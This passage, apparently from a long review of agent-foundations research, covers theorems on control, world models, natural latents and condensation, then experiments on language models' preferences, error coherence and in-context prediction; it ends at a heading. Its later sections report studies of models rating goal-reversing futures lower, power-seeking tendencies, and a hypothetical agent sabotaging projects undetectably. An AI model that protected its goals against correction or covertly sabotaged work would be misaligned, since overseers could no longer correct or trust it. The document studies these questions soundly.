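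If the controller is allowed to reset the bit to 0 whatever its value, even a blind controller can remove all the uncertainty, so *B* is one bit and good performance is no evidence of what the controller knows. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post that explains the theorem as a selection theorem, compares blind control to earplugs and informed control to noise-cancelling headphones, which have to pick up a sound before they can cancel it.

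The post's main example is a game with a random string of five bits. The player guesses the string, and the computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the original string otherwise. A player who sees nothing can lower the entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94, while one who sees the whole string can lower it to zero. The theorem implies that the player who lowers it to zero had at least four bits of information, although that player actually had five. The bound is correct but can be loose because *B* allows for every starting distribution, and a blind player could remove a whole bit if the string were always either 00000 or 11111.

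Touchette and Lloyd don't assume that the controller is rational, learns or has goals, so their result applies to both thermostats and people. Limited agents can meet its assumptions about as easily as those of any theorem about agents. The conclusion is weak as a result, because a controller can have information about the world without having anything most people would call a model of it, as a sensor wired directly to a switch does.

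### Recovering a model from behaviour

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that they proved only that a regulator that is optimal and adds no unnecessary noise behaves as if it first works out the system's state and then responds to it, though it need not actually work out the state.

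*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result closer to the original claim. The result assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the chances of moving from one state to another never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state and chooses without randomness. Given a goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences.

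From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two tasks. Suppose a lever works with probability 0.3. The agent can step left and then aim for the lever to work at most *r* times in ten pulls, or step right and aim for it to work more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, a perfect agent steps right, because the lever has a 62% chance of working more than twice. When *r* is 3, it steps left, because the lever has a 65% chance of working at most three times. An observer who sees only the first step in each case can infer that the lever works about three times in ten. More pulls give a more precise estimate.

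For an agent that does at least 90% as well as the best on goals of up to 101 steps, the bound limits the error in estimating a 50% chance to about 7.5 percentage points. The bound is much less useful for rare events. For a chance of one in a thousand, the permitted error is nearly five in a thousand, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

The result depends on the agent planning ahead. An agent that only wants a coin to land heads, and can choose between two coins, needs to know which coin is more likely to land heads but not by how much. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer cannot infer any limits on the individual probabilities from the choices of even a perfect agent of this short-sighted kind.

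Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. Agents no longer need to see the state of the world, and they may choose at random as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two tasks always does at least half as well as the best, and its choices carry no information.

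The second extension has the odd consequence, which Cifuentes discusses, that the theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the best agent moves at random until it has met the goal, perhaps without ever noticing that it has, and needs its knowledge of the probabilities only to choose its first step. This strategy works because the goals refer to hidden states and have no deadline. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, the agent might not need to know anything about the hidden world. Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem might be false if slowness were penalized.

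Cifuentes also showed that much simpler choices are enough. An observer can ask a perfect agent whether it would rather bet on the lever working once or on its failing several times in a row. If the agent would rather bet on three failures than on one success, but on one success rather than four failures, the lever's chance of working must be between about 28% and 32%. Each choice involves only two sequences of events, and as the sequences get longer, the number of goals the agent must handle grows far more slowly than in the original theorem.

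### Lookup tables

These results concern the information in an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues say they don't prove that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table that gave the right action for every possible history and goal would count as an agent under their definition, and an observer could recover the world's probabilities from it, but it would contain no beliefs, no goals and no search for a plan.

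Researchers at Dovetail and elsewhere use the term "agent structure problem" for the question of whether a system that reliably brings about some outcome must be built like an agent inside. If there is no limit on the system's size, it need not be, because a lookup table can copy any agent's behaviour over any finite period. Chess players already use such tables for endgames. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate to list the best achievable result for almost every legal position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults the list plays these endings perfectly without looking ahead.

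Limits on memory make lookup tables much less of a problem. A robot with ten yes-or-no sensors could have 2³⁰⁰ different histories after thirty steps, about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical system can store a separate answer for each. The theory of limited agents may therefore be easier in this respect than the theory of ideal ones, because limits force a system to reuse the same stored information across many histories.

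*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* uses the same idea to repair Conant and Ashby's result. If a regulator has to pass its observations through an information bottleneck, it may have to keep a model. Similarly, a doctor who must summarize a long case in one page, without knowing what the next doctor will ask, has to describe the patient's condition because there is no room to answer every possible question.

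Ruling out tables still leaves many possibilities besides agents. A system could combine thousands of rules of thumb, each covering many cases, without having a single model or goal. Another difficulty is that the program that made the chess tables did use the rules of chess to reason about consequences. So the agent-like part of a process may lie in whatever produced a system rather than in the system itself. For an AI, that could be the training procedure or the people whose writing it learned from.

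### Applying the theorems to trained systems

Touchette and Lloyd's bound holds for trained AI systems, but it is hard to apply. To apply it to an AI agent that manages a company's servers, someone would have to describe the servers' possible states and work out how much disorder a blind policy could remove. The guarantees of logical induction and infra-Bayesianism don't transfer to neural networks, because nobody trains networks to satisfy either framework's definitions.

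The theorem about world models falls in between. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Cifuentes's version fits them better than the original. The theorem also requires an agent to be competent at every goal of a given length, which is harder to meet. Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet this requirement. They made a random world with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on recorded paths through it. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The researchers could still recover the world's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length *n*.

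That is encouraging evidence that the result does not depend on perfect competence, although a world of 20 states is tiny. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other may be a more serious obstacle. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a file, for example, cannot get it back. The theorem does not cover worlds with such irreversible steps, and its bound is weakest for rare events. But safety researchers would most like to know whether an agent can foresee rare and irreversible accidents.

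## Whether concepts are fixed by mathematics or by the world

An observer can infer a world's probabilities from a competent agent's choices, but two agents with the same probabilities might still divide the world into different things. One forester sees a wood where another sees oaks, beeches and timber. If such divisions were arbitrary, people would have no reason to expect an AI's goals to be about anything that human language has a word for. If capable agents tend to divide the world in the same way, the cause could be mathematics, the world, or both. A theory of agents could likewise combine a form that anyone can derive with content that only observation can supply.

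### Falling apples and effective methods

Elizabeth's *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* (2024) is a conversation with Altair about how a field gets its basic ideas. The title alludes to Plato's advice to carve nature at its joints. The speed of a falling apple is an empirical matter, because anyone can drop one and check. Altair's example of a mathematical concept is an "effective method", the sort of procedure that Turing's clerk follows. He thinks the definition is useful even though it doesn't exist in the world, and nobody proposed it to predict anything. He puts agency in the same category, as a concept he already has and wants to characterise formally.

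Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations had yet reduced anyone's confusion, and Altair said it hadn't. He expects success to look like a framework that everybody reads and accepts, though he conceded that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense.

They also discussed chaos theory, which is hard to classify. It covers weather, eye movements and dripping taps, and Altair thought its main use was to tell people which systems they can hope to predict. One of its results draws on both mathematics and experiment. A simple model of an animal population replaces *x*, the population as a fraction of its maximum, with *rx*(1 − *x*) each year. As the growth rate *r* rises, the population first settles at one value, then alternates between two, then cycles through four, then eight. The gaps between the values of *r* where these doublings occur shrink by a factor that approaches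 4.669. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum found the same number in a whole class of equations whose graphs have a single smooth hump. In 1982 Albert Libchaber and his colleagues heated liquid mercury and measured about 4.4. The number can be derived from mathematics alone, but only an experiment could show that mercury behaves like these equations.

In *Abstract Mathematical Concepts vs. Abstractions Over Real-World Systems*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) tries to distinguish purely theoretical concepts from real-world ones. Ruthenis counts a vector as theoretical because it would be useful even in universes very unlike ours, and a tree as a real-world concept because it refers to a type of structure that the conditions on Earth produced. The game-theoretic agent is classed as theoretical, and human governments as real-world. The practical aim is an AI that reasons only with theoretical concepts,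 and so could solve problems in mathematics and engineering without considering how to affect the world.

One criterion Ruthenis considers is recurrence. Markets are part of how a shop, a country and some biological systems work, whereas "an Earthly tree" appears exactly once in a full description of the universe.

A reader objected that this is just simplicity under another name. An agent seems more abstract than a human because one gets it by removing properties, but whether the definition of "human" contains the definition of "agent" depends on the language of the definitions. Someone then has to choose that language, and AIXI has the same difficulty with its choice of universal machine. Ruthenis agreed that recurrence and simplicity usually go together but thought one could occur without the other. A long enough series of definitions, each simple given the earlier ones, could end in a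 mathematical concept as complicated overall as "tree". This shows that the two criteria differ, but it doesn't remove the choice of language, because someone still has to decide when two things count as occurrences of one concept.

Another reader suggested that "animal" lies on a continuum between "human" and "agent". Ruthenis placed animals firmly on the real-world side and offered a harder case, a genetic algorithm made more and more detailed until it reproduces evolution on Earth. Ruthenis guessed that each concept along the way would recur widely, appear in one place, or not appear at all. Some biological concepts already fit these categories poorly. Eyes with a single lens evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates, so they recur more than oaks do but much less than vectors.

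Another objection was that nobody can learn which concepts are abstract without first learning about the less abstract things they apply to. Ruthenis accepted this, and proposed training on data about the real world and filtering out the real-world concepts afterwards. So people or machines may find even purely theoretical concepts by observation.

### When two agents must share a concept

Theorists have since proved a result about when agents with different concepts can translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a problem that Quine made famous, that two theories can make identical predictions with entirely different internal machinery. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with hidden quantities of their own, which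 statisticians call latent variables, or latents. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

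If Alice's latent is natural, then any latent Bob chooses that meets the mediation condition determines it. Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent is part of that information, because either observation alone reveals it. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's latent determines hers only if X₁ determines hers and, by the same argument, X₂ does too. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each determines the other.

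Real cases meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that measures the errors in bits. If the two observations still share ε₁ bits of information given Bob's latent, and either observation alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

They work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the next 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias. The two batches are exactly independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero. Alice records which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, and it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's record on average. By the theorem, Bob has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty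 about her record, compared with a full bit for someone who knows nothing. His actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

Alice's record is not a natural latent, because it fails the mediation condition. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit. The bias meets that condition, but 1,000 flips can't determine it exactly because it has infinitely many possible values. Rounding the bias helps only partly. If Bob records only which tenth of the range it lies in, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about his record, and the batches still share nearly one bit that the record doesn't explain. Finer divisions reduce the unexplained information but increase the uncertainty. Flipping the coin more often doesn't help either, because the batches then share finer details of the bias. So when Wentworth and Lorell call the bias of a die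 an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, the approximation must allow a fairly large error.

The example is much cleaner if the coin comes from a bag that holds only two kinds, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each batch then identifies the kind almost with certainty, and the kind explains everything the batches share. Any two agents who model these flips well must have this concept or be able to construct it. The theorem holds whatever the world contains, but whether the bag holds two kinds of coin or a continuous range depends on the world. If most useful concepts work like this, mathematics sets the conditions for a concept to be shareable, and which concepts meet them depends on the world.

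The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on a lot from the start. They must make the same predictions about the two observations and divide the data into those observations in the same way. The theorem also does not cover translation, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims that most human concepts summarise the information about a part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Alfred Harwood, 2024) disputes this, and overlaps with an earlier essay arguing that such concepts depend on the observer. The theorem about natural latents can't settle the dispute, because it concerns which concepts agents could translate, not which ones they will form. Wentworth and Lorell give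 only an informal reason to expect agents to form natural concepts. They argue that a system with a narrow internal channel for its predictions would tend to send the smallest variable sufficient to make them.

### Filing information by question

A natural latent is a single quantity, whereas people's concepts come in large systems, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook labelled for any of them. The only aim is to minimise the amount of text in the notebooks fetched. Compression alone would favour putting everything in one dense book, but the clerk would then have to fetch the whole book to answer any question.

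*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, either animals (cat or dog) or tools (hammer or saw), and each of three words is then one of the two from that topic. One word carries two bits of information, but two words carry only three because they share the topic. If a clerk keeps a separate notebook for each word, answering a question about words 1 and 2 requires reading four bits, because the clerk reads the topic twice. With one-bit notebooks for the topic and for each word, the same question requires only three. If the clerk labels the topic notebook for words 2 and 3 only, the total returns to four, because the notebook for word 1 must then repeat the topic.

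A condensation is perfect when answering any set of questions requires reading exactly as much information as the answers contain. According to Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, this means each latent must be recoverable from any single observation it bears on, as a topic is from the word "cat". Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same data are perfect, then for any set of questions, the notebooks labelled for all of them (and perhaps for others too) contain the same information in both. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is the special case of this result with a single shared notebook.

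Perfect condensation is often impossible, and Demski notes that some data don't allow even approximate condensation. He also finds the filing system artificial and points out that the theory ignores how much computation is required, so it is another theory of ideal reasoners.

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory makes concepts too objective, and wants a theory in which agents can share concepts without assuming a single correct way to represent things. But Eisenstat's own theorems so far give conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to relabelling.

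Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, makes some progress towards his original aim. If two condensations are nearly perfect and their latents bear on clearly different sets of observations, he expects the latents to match one to one. Without that separation, he expects only that a few latents in one condensation determine each latent in the other. He sketches these results without giving full proofs.

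Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which a marker moves one step up or down at each tick. One modeller describes a walk of 1,000 ticks by recording the marker's height at tick 500, then at a point within each half, then within each quarter. Another does the same but starts at tick 480. Both descriptions separate the past from the future perfectly, and nothing about the walk makes either one better. The modellers can still translate approximately between them. Someone who knows the height at tick 480 can estimate the height at tick 500 to within about 4.5 steps, and also knowing the height at tick 510 reduces the error to about 2.6 steps. He asks whether the same holds for a magnet near its critical temperature, where regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions of the same shapes at every scale. Physicists have several ways of blurring out the detail of such a magnet, and nobody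 has worked out what the theory implies about how these are related.

If many concepts are like the heights in a random walk, agents could understand one another well without sharing a vocabulary. But their concepts would not be canonical, because each agent would have chosen its own way of organizing things.

### Whether trained networks agree

Wentworth and Lorell cite research on neural networks as evidence that different systems largely converge on common representations. In the main work, from 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "platonic representation hypothesis", that networks trained on different data and for different tasks approach a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could do more tasks resembled one another more. They also compared vision networks with language models, using about 1,000 captioned pictures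 from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, then counted how many of those pictures' captions were among the ten closest to the original picture's caption in the language model. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest overlap was only about 16%, compared with 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 16% indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain, a more cautious position than Wentworth and Lorell's summary.

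Evidence from 2025 is mixed. Rishi Jha and colleagues took pairs of networks that turn texts into lists of numbers and trained a translator between them without showing it the same text in both forms. The best translations had a similarity of 0.92 to the true lists, where 1 means the same direction. This would be impossible if the networks arranged meanings in unrelated ways. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found much less agreement between sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. They trained several on the same part of one language model with the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared.

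In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks with almost identical outputs. Each network drew one picture, such as a skull. People had bred some networks over many generations by choosing the images they liked, and the researchers trained others by the usual method to draw the same images. Changing one connection in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained one distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. This is consistent with the theorem about natural latents, because a latent can be computable from a network's internals without being neatly organized there. But it means that a guarantee that a translation exists isn't enough for someone who wants to read an AI's concepts.

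Part of the apparent convergence may also come from how similarity is measured. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise some standard similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what score unrelated representations would get. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

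Kirchner computed the condensation score for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2. On artificial data with seven shared concepts planted in it, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. When the shared concept was which of 50 words came first, it scored worse than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The autoencoder used features such as "the first word is gym", which were active about 2% of the time and carried 0.14 bits each. The older method's features were active about 20% of the time and carried up to 0.72 bits each. Kirchner admits that none of this tests Eisenstat's agreement theorem, and suggests training two autoencoders from different starting points and comparing their concepts. Paulo and Belrose's 30% is discouraging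 for that test, though they didn't select their autoencoders for good condensation scores.

The networks in these studies also share more than the world they describe. Most learned from pictures and text that people chose to put online, and people photograph what interests them and write captions in words they already have. The networks could be converging because of these human choices. Researchers could separate the causes by training one network on human text and another on, for example, recordings from instruments that no person had sorted. If the two still agreed, the world would be the better explanation. To show that mathematics fixes a concept, researchers would also need to vary the world, perhaps by training networks in simulations with different physical laws. If Ruthenis's classification is right, networks in most of these simulations should not learn "tree", but they should still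 learn "vector" and perhaps "agent".

### From shared concepts to a theory of agents

Even if agents agreed completely about concepts, most of a theory of agents would still be missing. A landlord and a tenant have the same concept of rent, but the landlord wants it higher and the tenant wants it lower. Causal and evidential decision theorists describe Newcomb's problem in the same words but choose differently. Natural latents and condensation are theories of how agents represent the world, and neither includes a rule for choosing goals or actions.

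These theories could still contribute to a theory of rational agents if researchers applied them to agents' behaviour. Suppose X₁ is what a system does in one situation and X₂ is what it does in another. The system's goal would be a natural latent if either X₁ or X₂ alone revealed it and if, given the goal, X₁ gave no further information about X₂. A strong chess program comes close, because any of its games shows that it is trying to win, and knowing this explains most of what its games have in common. A person who is generous at home and ruthless at work does not, because an observer at the office would infer the wrong goal. The definition would be the same for both, but researchers would have to watch a particular AI system in many situations to find out whether it has a goal in this sense.

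## What experiments on current AI systems show

Even with an exact definition of a goal, researchers would have to observe an AI system to find out whether it has one. Experiments by several groups have tested language models for consistent preferences, for behaviour that serves a single goal, and for predictions like those of an ideal universal predictor. Realists about rationality would expect AI systems to gain these features as they become more capable. In 2018, Ngo would have expected the systems to remain a jumble even as they became more capable. People who treat agency as a way of modelling systems would expect the ideal agent to describe a system well in some conditions and badly in others.

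### Choosing between outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question offered two outcomes, and the model had to answer with only A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, an algorithm chose the most informative ones, mainly pairs that looked close in value and that the model had rarely compared.

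They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they treated the utility of each outcome *x* as a random quantity with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

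Shah's objection that every behaviour maximises some utility function is weak here. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance, and a thousand fitted numbers cannot reproduce every possible pattern of 124,750 choices. They also tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting.

Utility functions fit the preferences of more capable models better, with capability measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Larger models also answered more decisively. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options contained a cycle, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with an election.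 When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

A realist would have predicted these trends, and they count against the expectation that a mind learned from messy data will have badly contradictory preferences. But the models learned from a great deal of human writing about what is good and bad. A system that ranked outcomes by how welcome most people would find them would have very few cycles, whether or not it had goals of its own. The models' utilities also became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. Such overlap could also explain the evidence that networks converge on shared concepts.

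One of their results fits this human explanation better than the realist one. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after a delay of up to 60 months, and worked out what delayed sum each model treated as equal to the $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which money loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. People tend to discount the future in the same way.

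An agent that applies a hyperbolic curve afresh each day will contradict itself. Suppose it divides every sum by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,200 in 15 months, worth $480 to it today, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. A year later, the $1,200 is still three months away and worth $923 to it, so it would pay to switch to the $1,000 it could have immediately. Exponential discounting, in which money loses the same percentage of its value for each month of delay, avoids this problem. But the hyperbolic curve fitted more capable models better, and the exponential curve fitted them worse. On this measure, the models were becoming more like people and less like the ideal agent. Mazeika and colleagues did not observe a reversal, because every question included an immediate option. They also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

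Instrumental convergence would lead AI systems to seek power and protect their goals, but the evidence for this was mixed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. However, they were also more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with scale. These results all come from models' answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that current models actively resist changes to their values.

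### Unstable answers

A utility function means little if it changes with the wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced the option labels A and B with others, and placed the questions after long, unrelated programming work. The recovered utilities correlated strongly across all versions, though they reported these comparisons only for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

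The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering A. Counting such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models, which supports this interpretation.

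GPT-4o might be indifferent, or it might have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which case a slightly larger sum would not settle the choice. Researchers could distinguish the two by raising the sum in small steps and recording where the answers changed. Averaging the answers across the two orders hides the difference, and a model cannot directly express a gap when the question allows only A or B. The finding that larger models have more complete preferences therefore mostly shows that they answer such questions more decisively.

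Other researchers have found much less stability. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values leading models expressed depended heavily on how the questions were presented. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. They take this as evidence that their method uncovers hidden values. It could equally mean that the model has no settled view and its answer depends on the question. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to test which answer better predicts what the model does when it makes a real decision.

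### Errors that follow no goal

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis, proposed by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein in a 2023 essay, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He supported it with a small survey. Four people listed AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well a single fixed goal could explain their behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held separately among living things, AI models and organisations.

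The survey measured opinions, and people may simply know more about the contradictions of a famous person than about those of an ant. A complicated life can also look incoherent to an observer who doesn't know how the person weighs many aims against one another. Hägele and colleagues therefore turned to the errors of AI systems, which they could measure. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

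Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the error that remains in the average of all runs, and variance measures how much the runs differ from that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. They interpret mostly bias-driven error as the consistent pursuit of a wrong result, and mostly variance-driven error as closer to an industrial accident.

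In the simplest example, a model attempts the same coding task 30 times, and *p* is the proportion of attempts that pass a particular test. The error, 1 − *p*, is the sum of a bias term, (1 − *p*)², and a variance term, *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance term's share of the error. If the code fails 27 times, the bias term is 0.81 and the variance term is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 10%. If it fails only three times, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90%.

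Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on difficult science questions, general knowledge, real programming tasks and questions about topics such as self-preservation. Their most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain only part of this. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, but when the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length, the longer runs were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

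Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were generally more incoherent, but this trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not show it on MMLU. Some of the increase may also come from how incoherence is measured. On a single programming test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate *p*, so a model that improves from 10% to 50% also becomes more incoherent by this measure. Something similar can happen in multiple choice when a model alternates between the right answer and one wrong answer. Improvement cannot explain the effect of longer runs, because they were no more accurate. The finding about length is therefore stronger evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's idea than the finding about size.

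The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues argue that people should not expect AI systems to act as optimisers unless considerable effort goes into making them do so, because almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed quantity. That argument is weaker than the experiment, because developers do not pick systems at random, and training on results can favour the rare ones that optimise.

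A realist can reply that these experiments measured noise in systems that were not yet fully agents. Soares expects the first minds to be a mess and to resolve their internal conflicts later. Averaging several answers does remove much of the noise. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, while the bias stayed about the same. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually cannot undo the action and average several attempts.

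The measure could also miss a consistent goal if an agent sabotaged a project in a different way each time, because its failures might look scattered. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and do not think the training objectives were badly wrong for them. They warn that when developers train for the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. So the experiment does not rule out that capable systems will pursue bad goals, and developers have released much more capable models since.

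The results on preferences and on errors can be reconciled, because *Utility Engineering* averages many one-letter answers and *The Hot Mess of AI* shows that averaging removes variance. In one example, which Hägele and colleagues picked for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between A and B in almost every run when they asked it about being disconnected. Mazeika and colleagues' method would have recorded these answers as near-indifference. A language model can therefore have orderly preferences on average, even if a single run departs from them. Someone who sees agency as a way of modelling systems would expect this, since a utility function describes the average answer well and a long run of actions much less well. But realists and sceptics can both accept it too, because they disagree about whether the departures will shrink as systems improve, and the evidence on model size is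 mixed.

### Predicting the output of random programs

Theories of ideal agents also describe ideal prediction. A language model can often learn a new pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. For instance, it may continue a made-up code after seeing a few examples. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) treats this ability as the result of training on many different tasks. Such a network predicts best if it works out its current task from the context, and the ideal way to do so is Bayesian inference. If the tasks came from a universal prior, which favours short programs, the ideal method would be Solomonoff induction.

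But language models learn from human text, not from the output of random programs. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, still argue that the models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. Wan and Mei used their theory to choose the examples in a prompt, favoring those where the model had been less confident of the right answer, and they report that this works. The result fits the theory, but almost any account of learning would predict that a learner gains more from examples it finds difficult.

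Wyeth (2025), in *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction*, ran a more direct test as a one-week project. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues had trained networks on data generated by universal Turing machines. Wyeth tested whether models trained only on text could predict such data without further training. He adapted the earlier experiment's software to generate 10,000 strings of zeros and ones from random programs, limiting how long each program could run. He then had several sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predict each next digit, and measured the probability they gave to the digits that actually followed.

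He compared GPT-2 with a network he had trained on random programs and with statistical models that predict each digit from a limited number of digits before it. He trained the network for 52,000 steps, instead of the 500,000 in the original experiment. Every version of GPT-2 easily beat the statistical models, and the network trained on random programs did only slightly better than GPT-2. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not consistently do better than smaller ones, although they seemed to have a slight advantage on long strings.

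The result matched Wyeth's prediction, and it is evidence against the view that such models learn only the habits of human language. But if training drives language models towards universal prediction, the larger models should have come closer to it, and on the whole they didn't. Wyeth calls the link to the theory very loose and concludes that the models may be doing something else that happens to work on this task.

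A much simpler ability might explain the result. Short programs often print repeating patterns, and a model that detected a repeated block and copied it would beat a predictor that looks back only a few digits. One reader of Wyeth's post suggested a more general explanation. If a model can express a very wide range of patterns, and simple patterns correspond to more of its possible internal settings, then even a crude search for settings that fit the data will favour simple patterns. The model's predictions would resemble those of a universal prior, even though it searched in a completely different way. Many learners would still share this tendency, but that is a much weaker claim than that they approach one ideal method.

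The choice of universal machine is also a problem for the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, as it is for AIXI. The claim is almost empty unless its supporters name the machine in advance. Wyeth considers it a stretch to treat the distribution of internet text as a universal prior for a suitably chosen machine. He expects in-context learning to resemble, at the very least, a universal prior already updated on some background information. That information would come from observing the world, so even this version of the claim combines a general method with facts that nobody could derive.

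### Training on random computation

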